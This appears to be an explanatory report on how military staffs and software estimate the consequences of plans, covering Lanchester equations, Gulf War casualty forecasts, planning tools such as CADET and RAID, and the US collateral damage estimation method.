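# Automatic estimates of the consequences of military plans, and how their costs are shown to human reviewers

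## How military staffs compare plans, and what a consequence estimate contains

Before a military operation, a commander's staff usually drafts more than one plan. For each plan, the staff estimates how many of its own people the force would lose, how long the operation would take, how much fuel and ammunition it would use, how it would affect civilians, and how the enemy would respond. For most of the history of staff work, officers made these estimates by hand, using experience, printed tables and argument over a map. Software now produces many of them. Some programs calculate the outcomes of battles from equations, some simulate battles vehicle by vehicle, and some extrapolate from records of past fighting. The newest programs are language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and write plans. Commanders choose between plans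 partly based on these estimates and may have little time to check them.

### From mission to decision

The US armed forces plan in a set sequence of steps. The central text is *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page lists as the keystone document for planning joint operations, those involving more than one service. Army staffs at battalion level and above use a closely related sequence, the military decision-making process. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), which is written for engineers who want to automate the sequence, gives its steps as mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of those courses of action, and a decision. US doctrine also includes a separate comparison step before the decision.

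In mission analysis, the staff works out what higher headquarters wants, by when, with which forces and under what limits. It collects facts, and where a fact is missing it writes down an assumption, which is an unconfirmed statement it treats as true so that planning can continue. Meanwhile, the intelligence staff studies the ground and sets out what the enemy is likely to do. Park and colleagues stress this work because a plan depends heavily on the enemy moves the staff expects. An error in that forecast carries into every plan that follows.

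The staff then develops courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. Staffs commonly draft two or three. To shape them, planners weigh their own combat power against the enemy's, but Army guidance on how to do this is thin. The Dupuy Institute's *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* posts quote guidance that calls the result "largely subjective" because it has to include morale and training as well as numbers. The same guidance warns planners against recommending a COA on force ratios alone, yet it includes a table of minimum historical ratios. The posts complain that nothing explains how to turn a count of troops or weapons into a value for combat power. The subjective figure still shapes both the COAs and the test the staff applies to them.

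The staff runs this test as a wargame, playing each COA move by move, as action, enemy reaction and counteraction. Typically one officer moves the friendly units and the intelligence officer plays the enemy, while the rest debate the result of each exchange and someone records losses, delays and problems. The staff then compares the COAs against a list of criteria, often weighted, and briefs the commander, who picks one, amends it or sends the staff back to work. None of these steps binds the commander. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff have described joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations.

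*AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (2020) sets out the usual criticism of the wargame: the process is manual and subjective, many assumptions go untested, and the staff may consider very few alternatives. Much of this is because the number of possible games grows quickly. Playing three friendly COAs against two enemy ones takes six games. If five assumptions can each be true or false, covering every combination takes 192 games, which is more than a staff can play by hand before an order is due.

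Assumptions also go unexamined because the staff wrote them down in order to stop arguing about them, and more time would not change that. In the wargame, the staff takes them as given. If the plan assumes that a bridge is standing, the staff plays every move on a map that shows it standing, and so cannot learn from the game what would happen if it were down. The officers playing the game usually drafted the plans as well, so they are probably less inclined than others to question them.

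The 2020 paper's remedy is a prototype that takes an initial friendly plan and an initial enemy plan, repeatedly proposes changes to the friendly one, and evaluates each change by running DAVINCI, a combat simulation that computes movement, detection, fire and losses from programmed rules and data. To limit the running time, the designers let the search consider only changes that make sense under doctrine. The prototype clearly addresses the shortage of alternatives, but it does less about untested assumptions. The simulation has assumptions of its own, and because the search changes only friendly moves, those assumptions stay fixed unless someone varies them too.

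### What the estimate contains

A consequence estimate is a statement of what would probably follow if a commander carried out a given plan, under stated assumptions. Since a plan does not fix its own outcome, the full estimate is a distribution: a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In symbols it is P(c | a, s, e, H), the probability of consequences c given the plan a, the situation s, the enemy response e and the assumptions H. Nobody knows the enemy response in advance, so a staff that wants one distribution for the plan has to average over the possible responses, weighting each by its likelihood:

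P(c | a, s, H) = Σₑ P(e | a, s, H) × P(c | a, s, e, H)

The weights P(e | a, s, H) depend on the plan, because an enemy reacts to what the force does. An estimate that uses the same enemy behaviour for every COA leaves out this reaction. The staff averages over possible enemy behaviour but treats the assumptions H as true. A probability conditional on H therefore does not indicate how likely H is, and a reader needs the list of assumptions to know what the probability means.

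Joint doctrine addresses the same matter in terms of risk, which the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines as "the probability and consequence of an event causing harm to something valued". Military risk has two parts. Risk-to-mission is the estimated probability and consequence of failing to achieve current or future objectives. Risk-to-force concerns the ability to provide and sustain enough military resources while pursuing those objectives. Under this doctrine, commanders should consider risk when they judge the likelihood of success, and planners should include ways to reduce it in the plan.

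A definition of risk that starts from an event is easy to draw as a grid, with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and one mark for each thing that could go wrong. Braxton, Brown and colleagues (2025), writing for professional cost estimators, call this grid the Risk Cube and think that the discipline built around it portrays neither likelihood nor consequence well. They contrast it with risk analysis, which starts from the range of possible outcomes and draws it as an S-curve showing, for each level of cost, the probability that the actual cost will be no higher. Their objection also applies to military plans. A loss that is certain has no natural place on a grid of things that might go wrong, so a plan sure to lose 50 people can look safer than it is beside a plan that might lose more but will probably lose fewer.

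In this report, "cost" means any adverse consequence of a plan: own losses, civilian harm, resources and time used, escalation, or options given up. Fuel, munitions and time are easy to estimate. A planner calculates fuel by multiplying the number of vehicles by distance and consumption rate, munitions by multiplying targets by rounds per target, and travel time by dividing the length of a road by the speed of the column. These costs have units, and every exercise adds to the records of them.

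A force can also count its own casualties and lost equipment afterwards, but forecasting them is much harder because they depend on the enemy. Civilian deaths are hard to forecast too, and the force that caused them may never obtain an accurate count.

Escalation, a change in what the adversary is prepared to do, has no unit of measurement. It may take weeks to show, and nobody can rerun the crisis with the other plan to compare the results. Legitimacy, the readiness of a population, of allies or of the public at home to accept the operation as rightful, raises much the same problem. Options given up are hard to measure for a different reason. A commander who commits the only reserve on Monday loses whatever it could have done on Wednesday, and to measure that loss, someone would have to estimate the consequences of plans that nobody has written.

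Consequences that have no unit of measurement can be left out of the comparison. A program that adds up losses, fuel and hours will return a total even if no one has considered escalation, and omitting escalation has the same effect on the total as entering it as zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that a force has to reach a town on the far side of a river. Plan A crosses a bridge. It costs 20 casualties if the bridge stands and 120 if the enemy has destroyed it. Plan B goes round by a longer road and costs 50 casualties either way. The staff puts the chance that the bridge stands at 80%. The average cost of Plan A is then

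0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 16 + 24 = 40 casualties,

which is 10 fewer than Plan B. Write p for the chance that the bridge stands, and the average for Plan A becomes 120 − 100p. That equals 50 when p is 0.7, so below 70% Plan B has the lower average.

| Chance that the bridge stands | Plan A, average casualties | Plan B, casualties | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 50 | A |
| 80% | 40 | 50 | A |
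| 70% | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| 60% | 60 | 50 | B |
| 50% | 70 | 50 | B |

The choice between plans A and B depends on a margin of ten percentage points in one person's judgment about a bridge. A commander who sees only that A ranks first and B second cannot know this.

The ranking also omits the worst case. By the staff's figures, Plan A's average of 40 casualties combines an 80% chance of 20 with a 20% chance of 120. If losing 100 people would leave the force too weak to hold the town, Plan A has a 20% chance of failing in its purpose, a risk Plan B doesn't carry. In the language of joint doctrine, a risk-to-force has become a risk-to-mission, and a commander could reasonably choose Plan B despite its higher average. The figure of 120 is also uncertain. If a destroyed bridge led to 170 casualties instead, with the probabilities unchanged, Plan A's average would rise to 50 and it would lose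 its advantage.

The staff must notice that the plan depends on the bridge before they will think to check it, and writing down the assumption helps them notice. Suppose a drone could report on the bridge before the force commits itself to either road. The commander would choose Plan A if the bridge stood and Plan B if it did not, for an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 casualties. That is 14 fewer on average than simply choosing Plan A, before counting any cost of the flight.

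The example is simpler than a real case. It treats the 80% chance that the bridge is standing as independent of the plan chosen. But an enemy who sees a column heading for the bridge has a reason to blow it up, so the estimate should use the chance that the bridge will stand if the force adopts Plan A, which may be well below the chance that it is standing this morning. The drone's report is reliable only until the enemy acts. The averages also cover only casualties, while Plan B takes longer and burns more fuel. If the delay lets the enemy reinforce the town, the estimate of 50 casualties may be too low.

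### Where the numbers come from

Software can produce figures like the 20, the 120 and the 80% in three main ways. Equations and simulators compute losses from programmed rules. They range from a few lines of battle equations to large systems such as AFSIM, OneSAF and JSAF. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reviews these three systems among the Defense Department's models. Statistical models fit a pattern to data from past operations or many simulator runs, then apply it to the new plan. A language model takes a description of the plan and the situation and produces a judgment, in words or as a probability, but may not compute a battle.

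Engineers can combine these methods. For example, Johnson and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School sketch one automated wargaming system that would help operational planners and another that would advise tactical commanders in real time, tracing second-order, third-order and later effects of each COA. Their study covers needs and conceptual designs, so it offers evidence of what the Navy might want from such a system, but no evidence that anyone can forecast third-order effects.

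Few field results are public. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, report that security rules and commercial secrecy leave few technical details or evaluations of complete COA systems publicly available. Outsiders have to rely on tests of components, exercises, and the few wars for which someone recorded both the forecast and the actual count.

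### Accuracy, visibility and examination

Any of these estimates can be judged by whether it is accurate, whether its costs and assumptions are visible, and whether anyone able to change the plan examines them. An estimate that meets one of these tests may still fail the others.

Accuracy is hard to establish from a single operation. If the force arrives and finds the bridge destroyed, the staff's 80% estimate was not necessarily wrong, because it left a 20% chance of that outcome. The proper test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the events that a method rates at 80% should occur. Testing this requires many forecasts and a record of their outcomes, and operations supply few of either. Because the commander carries out only one plan, nobody learns what the consequences of the other would have been.

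Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated losses distorts the record further, because that plan is more likely than its rivals to be one whose losses the staff underestimated. Its actual losses will therefore tend to exceed the forecast, even when the method has no bias across all plans. A program that searches thousands of variants for the lowest simulated losses makes this worse, because it will find variants whose losses the simulator underestimates.

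Visibility is about which assumptions the reader can see. The bridge example depends on four numbers and one condition, which would fit on an index card. A large simulator holds far more assumptions, many of them in code that its current users did not write. Park and colleagues credit rule-based systems with high interpretability and note that critics fault end-to-end learned models for lacking it. That lack is serious when an officer has to account for a decision afterwards. A language model will list its assumptions if a planner asks, and the list may be useful, but it may leave out the assumptions that the answer actually depended on.

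Examining an estimate usefully depends on timing and authority as much as on attention. An analyst who spots a weak assumption can't prevent deaths if they lack the authority to change the plan or if the order has already gone out. The commander can change the plan, but commonly sees the estimate last and in summary, after several layers of staff have already worked from it. Readers of machine output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Printing "80%" next to Plan A makes the assumption visible, but someone with the power to order Plan B must still ask where the figure came from before it is too late for the force to switch.

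## Predicting battle losses with equations, from the 1991 Gulf War to planning software

The best-known equations for computing battle losses date from the First World War. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published a pair of them in 1914, and M. Osipov reached similar ones in Russia in 1915 by studying the results of past battles. Programmers built versions of them into ground combat models in the late 1960s and early 1970s, without rigorous testing according to the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016).

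### The square law and Dupuy's factors

Suppose that two forces have x and y units left in action, and that each unit knocks out enemy units at a constant rate, k_x for one side and k_y for the other. Then

dx/dt = −k_y y and dy/dt = −k_x x.

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

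k_x x² − k_y y² = constant.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each member multiplied by the square of the number of members, so doubling the force's size helps as much as making each member four times as effective.

If 100 units fight 60 of equal quality until the smaller side has none left, the larger side finishes with √(100² − 60²) = √6,400 = 80 units, a loss of 20. If each enemy unit is 1.5 times as effective, the larger side finishes with √(10,000 − 1.5 × 3,600) = √4,600, or about 68 units, and its loss rises to 32. A 50% error in judging the enemy's quality therefore changes the predicted loss by 60%, and nobody can measure that quality before the battle. The result also depends on when the enemy stops fighting. If the 60 units are of equal quality but give up after losing half their number, the larger side loses only about 15.

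The square law suits aimed fire, in which every shooter can find a target. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) compares it with two alternatives. Under the linear law, meant for unaimed fire into an area, a side's losses depend on the product of both forces' numbers. Under the log law, they depend on the side's own numbers alone. If 100 units fight 60 equal ones until the smaller force is destroyed, the larger force loses 20 units under the square law and 60 under the linear law.

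Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and military historian, worked from records of past battles. According to the Dupuy Institute, he found that casualty rates fall in bad weather, in difficult terrain, at night and when the front line moves quickly, and that a force inflicts fewer casualties with each day it spends in combat. Divisions fighting in Western Europe in the Second World War lost on average 1% to 3% of their people per day of engagement.

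A modeller can turn such patterns into multipliers. A division of 15,000 that loses 2% a day loses 300 people a day. If rough ground cut losses by a fifth and bad weather cut them by a further tenth (figures chosen only for illustration), the estimate would be 300 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 216. The same multipliers can adjust Lanchester's k_x and k_y to account for circumstances that the equations leave out. But each multiplier is an average over past battles, so the modeller must assume that the next battle will resemble them.

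### Forecasts of US casualties in the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and over the next six months officials and scholars forecast how many casualties the United States would suffer in driving the Iraqi army out. Few wars offer a better public test of casualty forecasting, because several people using different methods put figures on record beforehand. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects most of these forecasts, and its *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) gives Dupuy's own figures for five versions of the campaign.

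| Forecaster | Method | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as the press reported in September 1990 | Defense Department computer models, according to the press | 20,000–30,000 | No figure |
| Army Personnel Command, early estimate | Probably older plans for defending Saudi Arabia | About 40,000 total losses | No figure |
| Barry Posen, political scientist, November 1990 | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 at the low end |
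| Joshua Epstein, Brookings analyst, December 1990 | His Adaptive Dynamic Model of combat | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Unknown | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, December 1990 to January 1991, four plans with ground fighting | His combat models and historical loss rates | 1,451–16,645, including a 50% margin | 564–2,068, before the margin |
| Trevor Dupuy, air campaign only | The same | 380–630 | 190–315 |
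| John Mearsheimer, political scientist, January 1991 | Judgment of the two armies' quality, without a model | No figure | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Army Personnel Command, mid-February 1991 | Unknown | 20,000 in the first five days | No figure |
| **Actual US losses in combat** | | **615** | **148** |

The actual figures come from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), which also lists 235 deaths from non-hostile causes. The ground war killed 79 Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The newspaper also reported that the Center for Defense Information, a research group, had forecast at least 10,000 deaths in a 12-week drive to Baghdad, which the Coalition never attempted.

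Almost every forecast was far too high. Epstein's lowest figure for deaths was seven times the actual 148, and the Central Command figure was 47 times. Dupuy's range for an air-only campaign included the actual total of 615 casualties, but the Coalition also fought on the ground, and his lowest total for any plan with ground fighting was more than double that. The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) reported that both Dupuy and Mearsheimer claimed success afterwards. Mearsheimer had the better case, although he had set only an upper limit, which 900 deaths would also have met. The scholars as a group did better than the Pentagon. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* credits nearly all of them with foreseeing a short, decisive war with far fewer casualties than Korea or Vietnam.

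Some of the early official figures were for a different plan, probably a frontal attack by a single Army corps. That attack might have caused thousands of casualties, and partly for fear of such losses the administration approved a flanking attack by two corps instead. The change of plan does not explain the estimate of February 1991, which was made when the flanking attack was days away. Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, traces the overestimates by planners at Third Army, the Army headquarters for the campaign, to the doctrine of the period.

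Wrong inputs account for part of Dupuy's error. He estimated that Iraq had 480,000 troops and the Coalition 435,000. A later Air Force survey put the Iraqi force at 336,000 in January 1991, and at 200,000 to 220,000 after desertions and bombing, while the Coalition had about 540,000. With Dupuy's numbers and troops of equal quality, the square law predicts that the Coalition loses the war. With 540,000 troops against 210,000, it wins but loses about 42,500. To lose only 1,000, each Coalition soldier would have to be about 40 times as effective as each Iraqi soldier. No forecaster used such a crude calculation, but it shows how heavily the prediction had to depend on a judgment of troop quality.

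In March 1991 Dupuy said he had underestimated the air campaign, the surprise the Iraqis suffered and the Coalition's superiority in combat effectiveness. With new assumptions, his model gave 70 killed and 417 wounded in the ground war, very close to the actual losses. But Dupuy chose those assumptions after he knew the result, and he did not publish the details. Epstein defended his own figures by saying, "The Iraqis didn't resist." If so, his figures applied only if the Iraqis resisted, and a reader in December 1990 needed an estimate of how likely that was.

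### Biddle's explanation and the replies

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that a lack of Iraqi resistance could not fully explain the Coalition's low losses. The Coalition had 240 dead from a force of 795,000, and he calculated that the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and most by more than ten. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing. Many conscripts at the border surrendered, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, stood and fought. Better Coalition tanks did not explain the low losses either, because the US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s-design tanks than the Army lost of its modern ones.

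Biddle attributed the low Coalition losses to an interaction between skill and technology. Iraqi units made mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and posting too few lookouts ahead of them, and new weapons let the Coalition exploit those mistakes with very few losses. At the Battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991, a US cavalry troop with nine tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. Biddle reran this battle in Janus, a combat simulator. When he removed the Coalition's newer weapons but kept the Iraqi errors, US losses rose about tenfold. He concluded that without the Iraqi errors, Coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts.

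In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) summarised and answered critics who had replied to him that year. Daryl Press held that technology and skill were each sufficient alone. He argued that Marines without the most advanced equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack at Burqan without loss, and that modern US tanks had won at Wadi al Batin against defenders he considered competent. Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier, whereas most of the war's fighting consisted of attacks on prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, he noted, at least 76 Iraqi tanks had scored only four to 11 hits at point-blank range. Thomas Keaney gave the main credit to air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave it to the Coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were. John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, had already criticised well-known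 analysts for paying almost no attention to Iraqi morale.

Biddle's evidence is strongest against explanations that rely on a single cause. His tenfold figure is weaker because it comes from a simulator that has its own rules for calculating losses. But if he is even roughly right, a planner cannot judge a force's effectiveness from a list of its weapons. He also found that partial improvements in skill do little for a defender, who must be very skilled before modern weapons become much less lethal. A fixed multiplier for troop quality would miss that threshold.

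### Kursk and the Ardennes

The Gulf War tested whole forecasts, while day-by-day records of two Second World War battles allow a narrower test of whether losses follow Lanchester's equations at all. The battles are Kursk, between German and Soviet forces in 1943, and the Ardennes, the German winter offensive of 1944–45. Analysts take the number of troops on each side each day, choose the coefficients that best fit the recorded losses, and calculate R², the share of the variation in daily losses that the equation accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

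Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that the square, linear and log laws fitted about equally badly. Pincombe and colleagues report fit values of roughly 0.1 for Kursk and 0.3 for the Ardennes. Earlier analysts had reached different conclusions from the same Ardennes records. Jerome Bracken used ten selected days and favoured the linear law, while R. D. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used the whole campaign, added air sorties and rejected both the linear and square laws.

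Thomas Lucas and John Dinges got a better fit for Kursk by counting only the troops who were fighting each day. R² rose to 0.62 for the linear law and 0.54 for the log law, but only 0.29 for the square law. When they divided the battle into four phases, such as attack on prepared defences and withdrawal, all three laws reached about 0.8. A forecast that used no equation and gave each day the average loss for its phase also reached about 0.8. Lanchester's equations therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy gained from knowing what kind of fighting was going on.

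Pincombe and colleagues found a possible reason. Soviet daily losses at Kursk closely followed the tonnage of German small-arms ammunition multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, with a correlation of 0.89, which seems consistent with the linear law. But from the fourth day on, the tonnage fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers. A headcount, which is what planners usually have, was therefore a poor measure of the enemy fire that caused the losses.

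The Dupuy Institute counts nine tests since 1975, none of which established the square law for land battles. The institute isn't neutral, since it promotes Dupuy's rival approach and compiled the data sets, but Lucas and Turkes reached a similar conclusion at the Naval Postgraduate School. Researchers are still adding detail to the models. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) separates tank losses caused by enemy tanks from those caused by enemy artillery. Adding coefficients usually improves a model's fit to a two-week battle, but may not help it predict other battles.

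In a 1991 white paper, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of the research organisation RAND wrote that the Defense Department was relying on combat models whose methods lacked a tested foundation, a wider weakness they called "the base of sand problem". The Dupuy Institute wrote in 2016 that many of their questions remained unanswered. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* found that casualty methods and simulations failed to reproduce important patterns in real casualty rates. Combat simulators, including some that now test plans written by language models, still use similar loss rules.

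### CADET: from a sketch to a timetable

From the late 1990s the US Army and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded planning software with built-in loss equations. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool. An officer enters a sketch of the plan with two to 20 main tasks, such as seizing an objective. CADET uses rules to break these into smaller tasks, 10 to 20 at a time. Before starting the next batch, it assigns units, finds routes, sets times, and estimates losses and supplies, because a unit that arrives late or short of fuel may need a different task.

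CADET also inserts enemy moves. If one unit has to pass through another's lines within range of enemy artillery, a rule adds an enemy bombardment, and a further rule adds fire from friendly forces on the enemy guns. CADET stops after this sequence of action, reaction and counteraction. The finished plan may contain 500 tasks, and an ordinary laptop of the time produced it in about 20 seconds. If the plan breaks a constraint, CADET highlights the problem and leaves the officer to fix it or accept the risk.

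The output shows how much of each unit's strength and supplies remains in each period. In one example, a unit's personnel fall from 94% of full strength to 83%, its weapons from 92% to 78% and its fuel from 99% to 88%. These are single figures with no ranges. The losses come from an adapted version of Dupuy's method, which the designers calibrated to the estimates of military professionals. Agreement with CADET's losses is therefore partly agreement with officers' opinions, which the Gulf War forecasts show can be very wrong.

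To compare CADET with human planners, the designers took five brigade-level scenarios from Army exercises, along with the planning tables that staffs had drawn up for them. A retired officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing each table CADET produced and changed 2% to 3% of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving officers, then graded all the tables without knowing which were CADET's, on a scale where 5 meant typical quality. CADET's tables averaged 4.2 and the staffs' averaged 4.4, a difference far smaller than the variation between judges. CADET took about 0.4 person-hours per plan, compared with roughly 16 for a staff. The staff figure is an estimate because nobody had kept records of the original sessions.

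This is good evidence that CADET saved time without producing visibly worse plans, but it is not evidence about losses, since the judges graded feasibility and completeness and the battles were never fought. Kott and colleagues also noticed that users had trouble understanding the computer's planning tables, even in a familiar format, and that they typically watched the plan grow step by step only a few times before trusting the program to run straight through.

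### RAID and Deep Green: predicting the enemy's moves

The enemy in CADET follows rules that the software's designers wrote in advance. DARPA's next program, RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), ran from 2004 to 2008 and tried to predict what a live opponent would do in a city battle. In the previous section's notation, it estimated P(e | a, s, H), the probability of each enemy response. One part of the software inferred the mood and aims of enemy teams from their behaviour. Another searched through moves and countermoves, as a chess program does, to find the enemy's likely actions and the best replies. A third looked for feints and hidden units.

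*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the first tests of RAID, from 2005. Experienced wargamers played about 60 insurgents in a simulator, against a commander with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles. The same commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with a staff of four and once with RAID alone. In nine pairs of games, the score for mission success, casualties and similar measures averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. The standard deviation was 10 points, and the statistical significance was 81%, well short of the usual 95%. Over both experiments, RAID did better in 11 of 18 pairs, compared with the nine or so expected by chance.

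RAID's predictions of movement were more impressive. The human staff's errors in forecasting enemy positions were on average twice as large. But both sides in these games could see every unit on the map, which no real force can do. Later tests gave the friendly side only about a fifth of the enemy's positions at the start. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) reports that 60% of RAID's estimates of current enemy positions then had an error of 76 metres or less, against 115 metres for the staff. The error is the distance one must search around the estimated positions to find half of the real ones, so it leaves out the half that RAID or the staff located worst.

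Kott and Milks defend comparing the software with human experts, because any absolute error depends on how well the enemy hides. Their definition requires P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ, where S is the true situation, S′ the software's estimate, S″ the experts' estimate and θ a chosen level of confidence. This is a fair test of whether software can replace a staff. A commander choosing between plans also needs to know the absolute error, since software can be more accurate than a staff and still be too inaccurate to rely on. RAID's results are also weak evidence about real casualties, because the simulator used probability tables to decide who was hit. The Army was nevertheless adopting the tool by 2008.

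DARPA launched a more ambitious program, Deep Green, in 2008. Commanders would sketch several options, and a fast simulator called Blitzkrieg would combine them with possible enemy actions to generate many futures. Crystal Ball would then compare battlefield reports with those futures, estimate which were becoming likelier, and prompt the commander to plan for them before they arrived. Updating from reports can correct a forecast of where units will go, but it helps less when every simulated future uses the same wrong rule for losses, because then none of them resembles the real one.

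### Thousands of options for a Swedish battalion

In November 2025, researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency published a method that combines a wide search with simple loss tables. In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) use it to work out where a defender should place up to 16 platoons to stop an enemy battalion advancing across Rådmansö, a peninsula north of Stockholm. They mark 14 boxes on the map where fighting could occur. Sixteen distinct platoons could be placed in these boxes in 14¹⁶ ways, about two billion billion, so the program searches for good layouts instead of assessing them all. It starts with 256 varied layouts, makes new ones by moving a platoon or combining two good layouts, and keeps the best 256. With ten platoons, it assesses about 4,500 layouts in seven and a half minutes.

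To assess a layout, the program moves both sides from box to box. When they meet, it classifies the fight by who arrived first and how long ago, then looks up each side's percentage loss for that kind of fight and the ratio of strengths. It repeats this until one side falls to 30% of its original combat value, at which point that side is out. The length of the fight is the length of the box divided by an advance rate. The final score is

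remaining enemy strength + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses,

and the lowest score wins. The weights put stopping the enemy well ahead of saving one's own troops, and a commander with different priorities might prefer a different layout. Varying the weights and the assumptions together would show whether the ranking holds.

By this scoring, seven well-placed platoons can stop the enemy's 16. The program ignores terrain and weather, which Dupuy found to affect casualties. Enemy platoons also follow fixed routes however the battle goes, so the search can place defenders exactly where the enemy will come. Schubert and colleagues show that the search is fast enough to be useful in some situations. They do not compare its plans with human planners' or the losses it predicts with those in any real battle.

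The evidence for the tables is thin. The loss percentages come from combat power tables taught at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth. The paper describes them as historical but names no battles, and the sources it cites are a student monograph and a force-ratio calculator. The advance rates come from Dupuy's work and have a clearer link to past campaigns. But they are for whole divisions, with a column for horse cavalry, and the program applies them to platoons.

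The loss table also contains jumps that are hard to explain. These are its figures for a deliberate defence against a deliberate attack:

| Defender's strength to attacker's | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 | 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's losses | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker's losses | 20% | 40% | 65% | 30% | 60% |

In the table, a defender who improves the odds from 2:1 to 3:1 inflicts less than half the damage. There may be a reason, such as attackers breaking off sooner, but then their losses should not double again at 4:1. An officer using the table by hand might notice the odd figure and disregard it. A program that tries thousands of layouts will tend to favour those that meet the enemy at 2:1, so part of the recommended layout's score may come from that one column.

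## Estimating civilian deaths before a strike

The loss tables in planning software cover soldiers on both sides, but not civilians. Armed forces usually estimate civilian casualties separately, one strike at a time. The estimate also has a legal function, because an attacker has to weigh expected civilian harm before deciding whether a strike is allowed.

### The legal test

The rule of proportionality is in Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that an attack is judged by what the attacker expected beforehand, whatever happened afterwards. Before comparing the two, the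 attacker must take precautions, such as choosing a weapon with less blast when nearby civilian buildings are at particular risk.

The rule sets no limit on the number of civilian deaths. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general and an architect of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that a strike can be lawful even if the attacker is nearly certain that civilians will die. Three deaths might be excessive for one target and acceptable for another, and officers have wide discretion in deciding which. If a commander reasonably expects two deaths and 40 people die, the strike may still have been lawful. A method that routinely underestimates deaths would therefore let commanders approve, in good faith, strikes they would have rejected with better estimates.

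### The US method, level by level

The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives the most detailed public account of such an estimate and sets out five levels of analysis. The Pentagon issued a newer edition in July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same five levels. The five-day course requires students to score at least 80% on each of two exams, then introduces automated tools in a one-hour lesson. Analysts can work by hand or with software such as DCiDE, which a 2019 Air Force document described as mandatory for this work.

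At each level, the analyst marks a danger area around the target and looks for civilians, civilian buildings and other protected objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the strike can go ahead under that level's restrictions. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where a narrower choice of weapon usually shrinks the danger area. For guided weapons, the levels work as follows:

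| Level | What the analyst examines | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's identity and use, and civilian objects within a radius that covers almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Civilian objects within the largest radius for guided weapons | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Civilian objects within the radius of one warhead with one fuse setting | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
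| 4 | How well nearby types of building resist blast | That warhead, normally set to explode underground or inside the target building |
| 5 | How many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure | A strike within the casualty limit, sometimes only by day or only by night |

Before the analysis can continue, the analyst must confirm that someone has identified the target, but is not responsible for the identification. At Level 1, analysts also pick out "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. These targets always need a casualty estimate, and analysts count everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence is more specific.

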